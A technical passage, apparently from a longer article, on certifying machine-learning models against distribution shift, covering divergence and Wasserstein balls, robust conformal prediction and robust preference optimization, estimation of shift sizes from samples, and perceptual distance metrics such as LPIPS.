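That allowance matters even if the new users come from the same population. Suppose 1,000 users report results, each based on 1,000 samples, and the developer wants 95% confidence. To get the theorem's upper bound on the share of users with an error rate of 30% or more, the developer takes the share with a measured error rate of at least 23% and adds 7.3 percentage points. In return, the bound holds for every threshold at once, so the developer can choose the threshold after seeing the data.

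The two measures also require different information from the devices. For an f-divergence, each device reports its ordinary loss once, and the server finds the most harmful weights. For Wasserstein distance, each device calculates its worst loss at several radii, and the server searches for the most harmful way to divide the total shift among users.

A claim can also give a rate instead of a radius. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, define a *fragility index* as the smallest k for which

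average error under Q ≤ τ + k · D(Q, P)

holds for every distribution Q. Here τ is a target that the user chooses. The error is a ranking error, which is the score the classifier gives to a negative case minus the score it gives to a positive one. It is above zero when the classifier ranks the pair in the wrong order.

In one example, two classifiers both give scores of 0.6 and 0.9 to two positive cases. The first gives the two negative cases 0.2 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 75%, an AUC of 0.75 and an average ranking error of −0.3. With KL divergence and a target of −0.2, the index is 0.40 for the first classifier and 0.70 for the second. The second is more fragile because it gives its misclassified negative case a higher score, and reweighting can make that case more common.

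The Lipschitz bound has the same form, with the original error as the target, L as the rate and W₁ as the distance. A rate covers shifts of every size, but it still depends on how distance is measured. An index of 0.40 per unit of KL divergence can't be compared with one of 0.70 per unit of darkness because the units are different.

### Small changes to everything and large changes to a few

Real shifts often combine slight changes to all the data with large changes to some of it. Aolaritei and colleagues use *Lévy–Prokhorov sets*, which limit the two separately. Every input can move a distance of up to ε, and up to a fraction ρ of the data can move any distance.

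They use these sets for conformal prediction, in which a classifier gives a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. Each label's score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives it, so unlikely labels have high scores. For 90% coverage, the standard method sets a threshold so that about 90% of the correct labels in a calibration set score at or below it. For a new image, it then includes every label that scores at or below the threshold.

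Suppose a shift can raise or lower any score by up to ε and then change a share ρ of the scores arbitrarily. Let F(t) be the share of right labels with a score of t or less before the shift. For a threshold q, the worst coverage is then exactly

F(q − ε) − ρ

If 90% of the correct labels have scores below q, 80% have scores below q − ε, and ρ is 0.05, coverage can fall to 75%. To restore it to 90%, the robust method uses the 95th percentile instead of the 90th and adds ε to it. With 1,000 calibration examples, a small correction for sampling raises the percentile to about 95.2. If ρ is 0.1 or more, no percentile is high enough, and the method has to include every label to guarantee 90% coverage.

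Each ε added to the threshold can greatly enlarge the sets. At a threshold of 2.3, the set includes labels with a probability of at least 10%. Adding 2 to the threshold lowers that minimum to about 1.4%.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the Lévy–Prokhorov method on MNIST and ImageNet with a target coverage of 90%. They added random noise of up to u to every pixel value and changed a share p of the labels, in three combinations: p = 1% with u = 0.25, p = 2.5% with u = 0.5, and p = 5% with u = 1. They repeated each test on 30 random splits of the data. The coverage of standard conformal prediction fell further below 90% as the changes grew. The Lévy–Prokhorov method and an existing method based on chi-squared divergence both reached the target. Their label sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

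Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-squared radius separately for each combination, because the noise levels did not indicate what it should be. For the radii of the Lévy–Prokhorov sets, they took ρ directly from the share of changed labels and set ε to 2u.

The weak point is the factor of 2, which stands for the Lipschitz constant of the score. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimating this constant from data gave a rather loose bound, so they chose a small value that worked. The coverage on these images is therefore an experimental result. The theorem guarantees coverage only for shifts that stay within the assumed limits on the scores.

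Aolaritei and colleagues also tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras in new places. With suitable values of ε and ρ, it reached 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 possible labels per image. However, they found these values by trying a range of combinations on the test images. A developer who has no labelled images from the new cameras would have to guess the values, and the researchers call for tools to estimate them.

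Another set, by Liu and colleagues, combines a Wasserstein ball with a KL ball. They use KL divergence in the order that lets the final distribution include new inputs, because a finite training set never contains every input that the true distribution can produce. They cite an earlier set by Bennouna and Van Parys that combines KL divergence with Lévy–Prokhorov distance to protect against both corrupted data and sampling error.

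### Training language models on preferences

Researchers have also applied several measures to a single task in training language models. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers to a prompt and which answer in each pair someone preferred. Future users may have different preferences, and the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three possible reasons: differences between annotators, biased selection and change over time.

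In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two versions of DPO, one that minimizes the worst loss over a Wasserstein ball and one that does so over a KL ball. For a simplified class of models, they proved that the error in the learned parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for both versions, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons.

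In one experiment, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were trained on preferences generated by a reward model and evaluated on different reward objectives. Both robust versions of DPO did better than ordinary DPO. This is evidence that either kind of ball can help, but it does not guarantee how the models will perform for a new population of users.

The two balls treat a reversal of preferences differently. Xu and colleagues assume that people choose between two answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the quality of each answer. Both choices are then always possible, so a KL ball around the true distribution can include people with the opposite taste. For a single pair of answers, if the share of people who prefer the first answer falls from 70% to 40%, the KL divergence is 0.19, and if it falls from 99% to 40%, the divergence is 2.09.

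However, a training set may contain only one recorded choice for each pair. The distributions in a KL(Q‖P) ball around such data can reweight the records but cannot reverse any choice, while a Wasserstein ball can also include distributions with reversed choices if the ground distance between the two choices is finite.

The ground distance therefore matters here too. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) defines Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared sets for aligning language models, and allows the ground distance between two different examples to be zero. If a developer chose a distance that compared only the prompts, reversing every preference would produce a distribution at Wasserstein distance zero from the original, so a Wasserstein ball of any radius would include it.

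Some recent methods do not rely on a single ball. *TPO* (2026) trains on a layered set in which both the mix of user groups and the prompts within each group can change. *3D-Learning* (2026) argues that common ways of training over Wasserstein balls can be too conservative, and that KL balls exclude anything outside the training distribution. It instead uses a diffusion model to learn the worst-case distribution. Its protection therefore also depends on which distributions the diffusion model can produce, so a radius alone cannot describe that protection.

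### When two claims are comparable

Two guarantees for the same model are directly comparable if one ball contains the other. Suppose one developer guarantees that the day and night model has at least 81% accuracy within a total variation distance of 0.1. Another has proved that L is at most 0.05 and guarantees at least 86% accuracy within a W₁ of 1. If darkness can only range from 0 to 10, W₁ is at most 10 times total variation, so the Wasserstein ball contains the whole total variation ball. The second guarantee is stronger because it covers more distributions and has a higher minimum accuracy. If darkness can range from 0 to 100, neither ball contains the other, and either guarantee could be more useful.

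When neither ball contains the other, a developer can still compare the guarantees on particular shifts, as in the first table of this section for shifts A and B. Both guarantees must apply to the same loss and the same version of the model. If one accuracy guarantee is for a model that adds noise to its inputs and the other is for the original network, the developer must measure the accuracy of both models before comparing the guarantees.

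A developer therefore has to report more than a measure and a radius. For KL divergence, the developer must give the order of the two distributions. For Wasserstein distance, they must give the ground distance, its units and the order p. For all three measures, they must also state which inputs are possible, whether the guarantee covers an average or individual users, and which limits on the model they have proved and at what level of confidence.

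For the day and night model, the 71% claim is that average accuracy is at least 71% on every distribution within a W₁ distance of 4 from the test distribution, on a darkness scale where day images are at 0 and night images are at 10. This assumes that accuracy on the test distribution is exactly 91%, that each image keeps its label as its darkness changes, and that accuracy never changes by more than 5 points per unit of darkness.

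## Measuring the distance from samples

A certificate that covers every Q within a W₁ distance of 4 from P is useful only if the new data are that close. Usually a developer has a test set from P and some unlabelled data from Q, and must use these samples to estimate the distance. For total variation, KL divergence and Hellinger distance, no method can give a useful upper limit on the distance without further assumptions. Wasserstein distance allows a valid upper limit, but in high dimensions that limit is often too large to be useful.

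### Why samples cannot bound total variation

TV, Hellinger distance and KL divergence between continuous distributions can't be estimated by treating each sample as a distribution, with equal probability on each of its points, and measuring the distance between the samples. Even two samples from the same continuous distribution almost certainly have no point in common, so the TV and Hellinger distance between them are 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, however much data the developer collects.

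Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that samples alone can't give a useful upper limit on the TV between two continuous distributions. Suppose a method returns an upper limit that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever P and Q are. If P and Q are continuous, the method must return 1, the largest possible TV, at least 95% of the time, even when P and Q are identical. This is true in one dimension and for any sample size.

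To see why, suppose we draw a huge list of points from P and another from Q, then sample from the lists instead. The lists have no points in common, so the TV between them is 1. But if the lists are long enough, 1,000 random points from each look just like 1,000 points drawn directly from P and from Q. A method that correctly returns 1 for the lists therefore has to return 1 for P and Q too.

The result extends to KL divergence and Hellinger distance. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, any finite upper bound on KL divergence implies an upper bound on TV below 1, as does any upper bound on Hellinger distance below 1. A method that reliably gave either bound from samples would therefore contradict the theorem.

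The theorem does not strictly apply to digital images, because they form a finite set, but the number of samples needed is still impractically large. For data with K possible values, Hore and Barber cite results showing that estimating TV takes many more than K/log K samples. Even distinguishing a TV of zero from some fixed positive value takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples. For 32 × 32 colour images, K is about 10^7,398.

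Lower limits are much easier to estimate, because the change in the probability of any single event is a lower limit on TV. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 images from before shift A and 1,000 from after it, and finds that night images make up 10% of the first sample and 50% of the second. TV is then at least 0.34, with 95% confidence. A lower limit can show that a shift is too large for a certificate, but it can't show that the shift is small enough.

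The developer has to assume something about P and Q to get an upper limit on TV. If only the mix of day and night has changed, TV equals the change in the share of night images, and the same data show that it is at most 0.46. *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models* (2026) assumes that each density is close to a combination of known functions. When the data do not determine the combinations well enough, the paper's audit returns a limit of 1, which counts as inconclusive.

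Hore and Barber instead propose measuring *blurred total variation*, which is the TV between the two distributions after adding the same kind of noise to both. With 1,000 samples from each distribution, the true blurred TV is at most 0.055 above the value measured on the samples, at 95% confidence. If a model adds such noise to its inputs, this bound limits how much its outputs can change between the distributions, such as the share of images it labels "pedestrian". Limiting the change in its accuracy would require measuring blurred TV between labelled pairs, which requires labels from Q.

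### Density ratios and variational estimates

Developers often estimate the density ratio q/p. The slides of the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) describe the usual method. Mix equal numbers of inputs from P and Q, and train a *discriminator*, a classifier that predicts which distribution each input came from. If r(x) is the probability that x came from P, then

q(x)/p(x) = 1/r(x) − 1

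In shift A, one in six night images comes from P, so the ratio is 6 − 1 = 5. The average of the ratio's logarithm over samples from Q then estimates KL(Q‖P).

The ratio can also make a certificate unnecessary, because weighting each test case by its ratio gives the accuracy on Q under covariate shift. According to the slides, this fails if Q produces inputs outside the support of P, and the weights become large where P has little probability.

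Variational estimators are based on an inequality instead. Rearranging the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives, for every bounded function g,

KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[g] − log E_P[exp(g)]

The developer trains a network g to make the right-hand side as large as possible. For shift A, a function that is 1 on night images and 0 on day images gives 0.34. The logarithm of the density ratio gives the true value, 0.51. Apart from sampling error, any other g gives a value that is too low. A developer who used the result as a radius could therefore certify too small a ball.

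A discriminator gives a similar lower bound on TV. If it correctly classifies a fraction a of an equal mixture of the two distributions, TV is at least 2a − 1. Weber and colleagues note that under covariate shift, unlabelled data could in principle be enough to estimate the Hellinger distance their certificate needs, but they call estimating f-divergences in practice "largely an open problem".

### Sampling rates for Wasserstein distance

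For data in a bounded region, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks to zero as the sample size n grows. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, show that if extreme values are rare enough, the average W₁ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) in one dimension and n^(−1/d) in d > 2 dimensions. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein distance*, credit Richard Dudley with showing that the distance cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/d) for any distribution with a density.

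We can see where this rate comes from by dividing a d-dimensional cube into n equal cells and drawing n points uniformly from the cube. About 37% of the cells will contain no points. The probability in those cells has to move to points in other cells, typically over a distance comparable to the width of a cell, which is proportional to n^(−1/d).

Halving the error therefore takes about 2^d times as much data when d is more than 2:

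| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 26 | 67 million times |
| 3,072 | about 10^925 times |

The last row is for a distribution that fills the whole space of 32 × 32 colour images, but real images vary in far fewer ways. Weed and Bach define the dimension of a distribution by how many small balls it takes to cover almost all of its probability, and prove that this intrinsic dimension determines how fast the error falls as the sample grows. Liu and colleagues estimated it at about 26 for CIFAR-10. At that dimension the error falls much faster than in the last row, but 100 times as many images would still reduce it by only 16%.

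Convergence can also be faster at first if the data form a few tight clusters. With a small sample, most of the error then comes from misestimating each cluster's share of the data, and that error shrinks as n^(−1/2). The slower rate appears only when the remaining error comes from the positions of points within the clusters.

*Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) notes that, in general, every estimator of the Wasserstein distance suffers from this difficulty. If P and Q differ only in a few directions, searching for those directions can give a much better convergence rate, but the same paper finds evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve that rate.

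### A valid upper limit on W₁

The slow rate makes the estimate of W₁ too large on average, which is safer for a certificate than an underestimate. For a fixed 1-Lipschitz function, the difference between the sample means equals, on average, the difference between the true means. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the distance between the samples is the largest such difference over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so its average is at least W₁(P, Q).

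If the input space has diameter D, replacing one of n points changes the measured distance by at most D/n. The argument that Hore and Barber use for blurred TV then gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

W₁(P, Q) ≤ W₁(Pₙ, Qₘ) + D √( ½ log(1/α) · (1/n + 1/m) )

Here Pₙ and Qₘ are samples of n and m points. On a darkness scale from 0 to 10, 1,000 images from each distribution give a margin of 0.55 at 95% confidence. If the measured distance after shift A is 4, the true distance is at most 4.55 at that confidence level.

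The margin weakens the guarantee much more for whole images. The space of 32 × 32 colour images has a diameter of 55, so 10,000 images from each distribution give a margin of 0.96. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, a smoothing certificate at that radius allows accuracy to fall by 66 points, even if the measured distance is zero. The measured distance will also be above zero, because two samples of photographs contain different pictures.

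The method also fails for the ground distance that Kumar and colleagues use, which is infinite between points with different labels. Even two samples from P rarely contain exactly the same number of each label, so the measured distance between them is usually infinite.

The Pennsylvania slides instead suggest training a discriminator whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and using the difference between its average outputs on P and Q as the estimate. By duality, this difference is a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance, apart from sampling error, so it can understate the shift.

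### Entropic and sliced distances

Two common variants of Wasserstein distance are easier to estimate because they measure something slightly different. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, study *entropic* transport, which adds to each transport plan's cost a penalty of ε times the KL divergence of the plan from one that pairs inputs independently.

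For smooth costs such as squared distance, the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. However, the bound on this error includes the factor e^(κ/ε), where κ depends on the cost function and the size of the space. If κ is 3, this factor is about 20 at ε = 1 and about 10¹³ at ε = 0.1. In experiments with uniform data on a cube, convergence was similar for all ε ≥ 1 and slower for smaller ε.

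Entropic cost is never below the ordinary transport cost, so it is a safe but possibly loose upper bound. The *Sinkhorn divergence* subtracts the costs of matching each distribution with itself, so that identical distributions get a value of zero. The corrected value can be smaller than the true transport cost, so it is not safe to use as the radius in a certificate.

The *sliced* Wasserstein distance projects the data onto lines in random directions and averages the Wasserstein distances along them. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that its error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, for data in a ball of radius 1. But projection shortens distances, so for the two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, the sliced distance is only about 0.08, while W₁ is 5.5 under the straight-line norm. Using 0.08 as the radius of a W₁ ball would understate the shift by a factor of almost 70.

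### When the radius is known by construction

Under label shift, the distance depends only on how common each class is. If p_k and q_k are the frequencies of class k, Weber and colleagues give

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)² )

This would be 0.22 for the two electrocardiogram collections described earlier if they differed only in their share of heart attacks. But as with shift A, a developer who knows the new frequencies can calculate the new accuracy without a certificate.

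For a synthetic or adversarial shift, Kumar and colleagues use the average size of the changes to the inputs as the Wasserstein distance. This average is only an upper bound on the distance, as is the average change under any coupling. If an attack turned some day images into night images and just as many night images into day images, the changes would be large, but the distribution of darkness would stay the same.

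A developer can use the same idea for some natural shifts. Before replacing a camera, they could photograph the same scenes with the old camera and the new one. The average distance between paired photographs estimates an upper bound on W₁. If 1,000 pairs differ by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0016, however many pixels the images have. The labels also match, because both photographs in a pair show the same scene. This method measures the effect of the camera, but not any change in where people use it.

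### Distances for a class of models

TV is hard to estimate because it covers every possible event. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010) consider only the events that a chosen class of models H can pick out. Their *H-divergence* is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to such an event.

For their bound on accuracy, the events are disagreements between two models in H. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities of a disagreement under P and under Q. For two labels and any model h in H,

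err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + d + λ

Here err_P and err_Q are error rates, and λ is the lowest value of err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) for any single model h* in H.

The proof of the bound uses the model h* that attains λ. On data from Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d higher under Q than under P. Under P, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

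We can estimate d from unlabelled samples if the class is simple enough, and the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2). But a class of large networks may be able to label the sampled images in any way, and then the measured d is always 1, as it was when we measured TV directly between samples.

λ depends on labels from Q. When cats and dogs swap labels, d is 0, but every model's error rates before and after the swap add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. A developer who drops λ because it is usually small assumes that some model in H works well on both distributions.

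*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the means of very smooth functions. It uses a *kernel* k(x, y), which measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) on the darkness scale, MMD is 0.57 for shift A and 0.09 for shift B, so it ranks the shifts in the same order as W₁.

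*Statistical optimal transport* proves that if the kernel k never exceeds 1, the average MMD between a sample and its source is at most 1/√n. For 10,000 images, this bound is 0.01, whatever the number of pixels. According to the book, however, MMD is easy to estimate partly because it is less sensitive to differences between distributions. MMD also bounds the change in a model's loss only if the loss is smooth in the sense defined by the kernel. This condition suits kernel methods but is difficult to establish for a deep network.

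### Tests that detect a shift

A detection test checks whether P and Q differ at all. In the University of Pennsylvania slides, a developer trains a discriminator and measures its accuracy on new images, half from each distribution. If P and Q are the same, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right. With 1,000 images, 527 or more correct predictions would then occur less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of a shift.

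A lower score does not show that the shift is small. If TV is 0.05, the best possible discriminator is right only 52.5% of the time, so it would usually fail this test. But a shift of that size could lower a model's accuracy by five percentage points.

Extra dimensions can also make a shift harder to detect. Hore and Barber simulated 200 samples from each of two Gaussians in 20 dimensions, whose means differed only along the first coordinate. Blurred TV between the samples clearly distinguished larger shifts from smaller ones when the other 19 coordinates hardly varied, but when they varied about as much as the first, the results were nearly the same with or without a shift.

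### Choosing a radius

Suppose a developer has proved that the day and night model's accuracy changes by at most 5 points per unit of darkness, and measures a W₁ of 4 after shift A using 1,000 images from each distribution. Adding the sampling margin raises the radius to 4.55 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 71% to 68%. This calculation treats the 91% accuracy under P as exact. If that figure also came from a test with 95% confidence, the combined guarantee would hold with only 90% confidence.

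Labelling the 1,000 new images would give a better result. The model would get about 75% of them right, which would show with 95% confidence that its accuracy on Q is at least 71%. This requires no limit on how quickly accuracy changes, and it avoids an assumption about the labels that can't be checked with unlabelled images.

A certificate is therefore most useful when labels from Q are expensive or Q does not exist yet. If Q does not exist yet, the developer has to choose the radius from experience, for example by measuring how far the data shifted in earlier deployments. The guarantee covers every shift up to that size, but the developer cannot be sure from old data that the next shift will be no larger.

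## Distance functions and perceptual change

A Wasserstein certificate depends on a ground distance between individual inputs. For images, researchers often use a norm on the pixel values. Under such a norm, a change that nobody would notice can be larger than one that removes an object from the picture.

### Where pixel distances go wrong

Suppose a 32 × 32 colour image, with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, shows vertical black and white stripes, each four pixels wide. If the stripes move sideways by one pixel, one column in every four switches between black and white. That changes 768 values by 1, so the Euclidean distance from the original is √768 ≈ 27.7. Replacing the stripes with uniform grey changes all 3,072 values by 0.5, which gives the same distance.

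Small distances can mislead too. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 10 pixels of a street scene and differs from the road behind by 0.3 in each colour value. Painting over the pedestrian moves the image by 0.3 × √30 ≈ 1.64, slightly less than brightening the whole picture by 0.03 does.

| Change to the image | Euclidean distance | Largest change in any value |
|---|---|---|
| Move the stripes by one pixel | 27.7 | 1 |
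| Replace the stripes with grey | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| Tint a white image pink by halving green and blue | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Brighten every value by 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.03 |
| Paint over the pedestrian | 1.64 | 0.3 |

The largest-coordinate norm ranks the last two changes correctly, but it rates the one-pixel move as twice as large as erasing the stripes.

These rankings limit what a certificate can guarantee. Under the Euclidean distance, a W₁ ball of radius 1.7 contains the distribution in which every image is slightly brighter, but also one in which every such pedestrian has vanished. In Kumar and colleagues' setup, each image keeps its label when it changes, so the empty road still counts as a "pedestrian" image. No model can label those pictures correctly and also recognize an ordinary empty road. The guarantee at this radius must therefore be weak for pictures of distant pedestrians, even if the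 model ignores brightness.

Experiments with people confirm that pixel distances are poor guides to perceptual change. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the well-known example of blurring, which greatly changes how a picture looks but moves it only a short Euclidean distance. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes an earlier study that collected 11,524 human comparisons of satellite images. Two standard measures agreed with people about as often as random guesses would. One, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, ranks altered versions of an image exactly as Euclidean distance does. The other, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

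### Distances built from transformations

Kumar and colleagues use a transformation distance that assigns small values to colour changes. Tinting a white image pink moves it 22.6 in Euclidean distance but only 0.82 in colour shift. Multiplying all three channels by the same number has no effect after rescaling, so the shortest route to pink raises red a little and lowers green and blue a little. With colour noise of σ = 10, such a shift lowers accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, whereas with pixel noise of σ = 0.5 the certified bound on the drop would be 100 points.

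However, no colour adjustment can move the stripes by one pixel, so the colour distance between the original image and the moved one is infinite. A few such images are enough to make the Wasserstein distance infinite. If a camera reddens every picture and dust spoils one in a thousand, the colour certificate does not apply, even to the other 999. A developer can fix this by treating the spoiled pictures as a separate shift with a total variation of 0.001, which can lower accuracy by at most another 0.1 percentage points.

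Some families also work in only one direction. Two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to one blur whose variance is the sum of theirs, so blurring has the additive property that the smoothing theorem needs. But blurring can't sharpen an image, so the distance from a sharp image to its blurred version is finite, while the distance back is infinite. A certificate based on this distance would cover a new camera that is blurrier than the old one, but not a sharper one. Kumar and colleagues' proof for brightness and saturation likewise covers only parameters that are zero or positive.

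### Guarantees that are the same at every distance

For two kinds of colour change, Kumar and colleagues found noise that makes the guarantee independent of the Wasserstein distance.

The first is the random hue rotation from the earlier example of coloured digits. The model adds the same random angle δ to every pixel's hue, so a pixel with hue h has noisy hue h + δ before a shift of θ and h + θ + δ after it. Both are uniform on the circle, and the differences in hue between pixels stay the same, so the noisy copies have the same distribution. The bound ψ on the total variation between them is therefore 0.

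The certified accuracy is then the noisy model's accuracy on the original data, with an allowance for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues got their highest certified accuracy, 87.9%, from a network they trained with random rotations over the full circle.

For colour shifts, which multiply each channel by its own factor, the model selects red, green or blue at random. It rescales that channel so that its largest value is 1 and sets the other two to zero. The rescaling cancels the shift's factor, so the three possible pictures are the same before and after the shift. This random selection is the noise that produces the constant 87.1% accuracy mentioned earlier.

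The same method would work for the stripes. If pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter on the other, a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 positions. A model that chooses one of them at random is equally accurate after any such shift. But when a real camera turns slightly, it loses scenery at one edge and gains scenery at the other. No wraparound shift produces that picture, so its distance from the original is infinite.

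As with the coloured digits, the noise destroys the information that the shift changes. If half the tomatoes in a set are ripe and only hue distinguishes them from the rest, a model whose inputs have random hues has 50% accuracy before and after any hue shift.

### Weather and facial expressions

In the conclusion to the first version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues write that their distances are "predefined non-learnable functions" and may not suit more sophisticated shifts such as perceptual changes. They leave changes in weather patterns, user preferences and facial expressions to future work. The later version suggests adapting the certificates to transformations that a model can learn.

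It is difficult to define a distance by hand for perceptual changes such as rain or a smile. Rain adds streaks in random places, darkens the road and creates reflections that depend on the shape of the street. A short list of parameters cannot describe how to turn a given dry photograph into a given wet one, and it is not obvious what adding two rain changes together would mean. A smile moves different pixels on every face and can reveal teeth that the original picture did not show. Researchers have therefore tried to learn a distance, or the set of possible changes, from data.

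### Distances fitted to human judgements

Zhang and colleagues introduced *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS), which compares two images by how a neural network responds to them. The network has usually learned another task first, such as sorting photographs into classes. LPIPS works as follows:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer gives a list of numbers, one per channel, for every position in the image.
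2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Multiply each channel by a weight, and take the squared Euclidean distance between the two images' lists at each position.
4. Average over positions and add up the layers.

To choose the weights and test the result, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. In most, a person saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour changes and small movements, as well as the outputs of image-processing networks.

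| Method | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| Features of AlexNet, a classifier | 68.9% |
| Features of VGG, a larger classifier | 67.0% |
| Euclidean distance | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |

These network scores do not use the fitted weights. AlexNet's features score about halfway between Euclidean distance and a person. People agree with one another only 73.9% of the time because many comparisons are close. A method that always chose the majority answer would score higher than a typical person.

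Retraining an entire network on human judgements improved its agreement with people on the distortions in the training set, but on the outputs of real image-processing programs it agreed with them less than the original features did. Keeping those features and fitting only their weights usually gave a small improvement on such outputs.

Zhang and colleagues also found that features that are better for classification tend to match human judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64 across methods. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) notes that, for metrics like LPIPS, perceptual performance can fall as the underlying classifier improves, so a developer cannot assume that a newer classifier will provide a better ground distance. The paper proposes a distance based on linear prediction instead of deep features.

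### Training against perceptual attacks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a version of LPIPS to define which changes an attacker may make. They first tested how well it matched human perception. Participants saw an original picture and an altered one for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. The altered pictures came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change. This correlation is between averages for each kind of attack, so LPIPS may be less accurate for individual pictures.

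The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms gave very different distances to attacks that were similarly visible. A ball in either norm large enough to include a recolouring would also include pixel noise far stronger than anyone needs to guard against. LPIPS gave these attacks similar distances, so one moderate radius could cover them all.

*Perceptual adversarial training* minimizes the worst loss over all images within a chosen LPIPS distance of each training image. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly for a deep network, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with a fast attack. They tested the trained networks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, against five attacks not used in training: two bounded by pixel norms, one that warps the image, one that recolours it and one that exploits JPEG compression.

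| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy when any of the five attacks may be used | Accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS attacks | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training with LPIPS protects against a wider range of changes than training with a pixel norm, but it does not certify a minimum accuracy. An attack that searched the LPIPS ball directly reduced accuracy to 2.4%, so any valid guarantee for that ball could be at most 2.4%, plus sampling error. The 32.5% accuracy under the five attacks is also only an upper bound, because stronger versions of those attacks could lower it.

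### Changes learned from pairs of images

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) learns the possible changes themselves. The developer collects pairs of images, such as the same room under two kinds of lighting, and trains a *conditional variational autoencoder* on them. One part of this network, the encoder, compresses the difference between the two images into a short list of numbers z. Another part, the decoder g, takes the original image x and the list z and rebuilds the altered image. The set of permitted changes to x is then

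{ g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

A short vector z now describes the change, as a short list of colour parameters did before, but nobody has to write a formula for it. Wong and Kolter define measures of how well such a set fits real pairs and prove that their method satisfies the properties they require. They use the sets to train models to withstand common image corruptions and changes in lighting, and to certify their robustness.

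This is a way to do certification through a generative model. If a developer knows x, they can add noise to z and bound how much the average answer changes as z moves, just as with pixel noise. In use, though, the model being certified receives only the altered photograph, not x or z. Additive composability solves this problem for colour shifts, but a decoder doesn't generally have that property. If the developer feeds an altered photograph back into the decoder with new noise, the result may not match any image the decoder could have produced from the original.

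The guarantee also covers only images that the decoder can produce. Suppose the decoder reproduces real changes in lighting with an error of 0.02 in each pixel value. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the real photograph lies a Euclidean distance of about 1.1 from the nearest image the guarantee covers. Using pixel noise of σ = 0.5 to extend the guarantee to that photograph would allow accuracy to fall by up to another 73 points. Images with kinds of lighting that are missing from the training pairs may be much further away.

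### Perceptual metrics in 2025 and 2026

Recent metrics match human judgement better than LPIPS on many tasks. DreamSim (2023), the usual point of comparison, combines several large vision networks and was trained on people's judgements of synthetic images. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested metrics on 10,000 pairs of texture samples for each method of generating textures. A good metric should assign a smaller distance to two samples of the same real texture than to a real sample and a generated imitation. Of the metrics compared, DreamSim did this most consistently.

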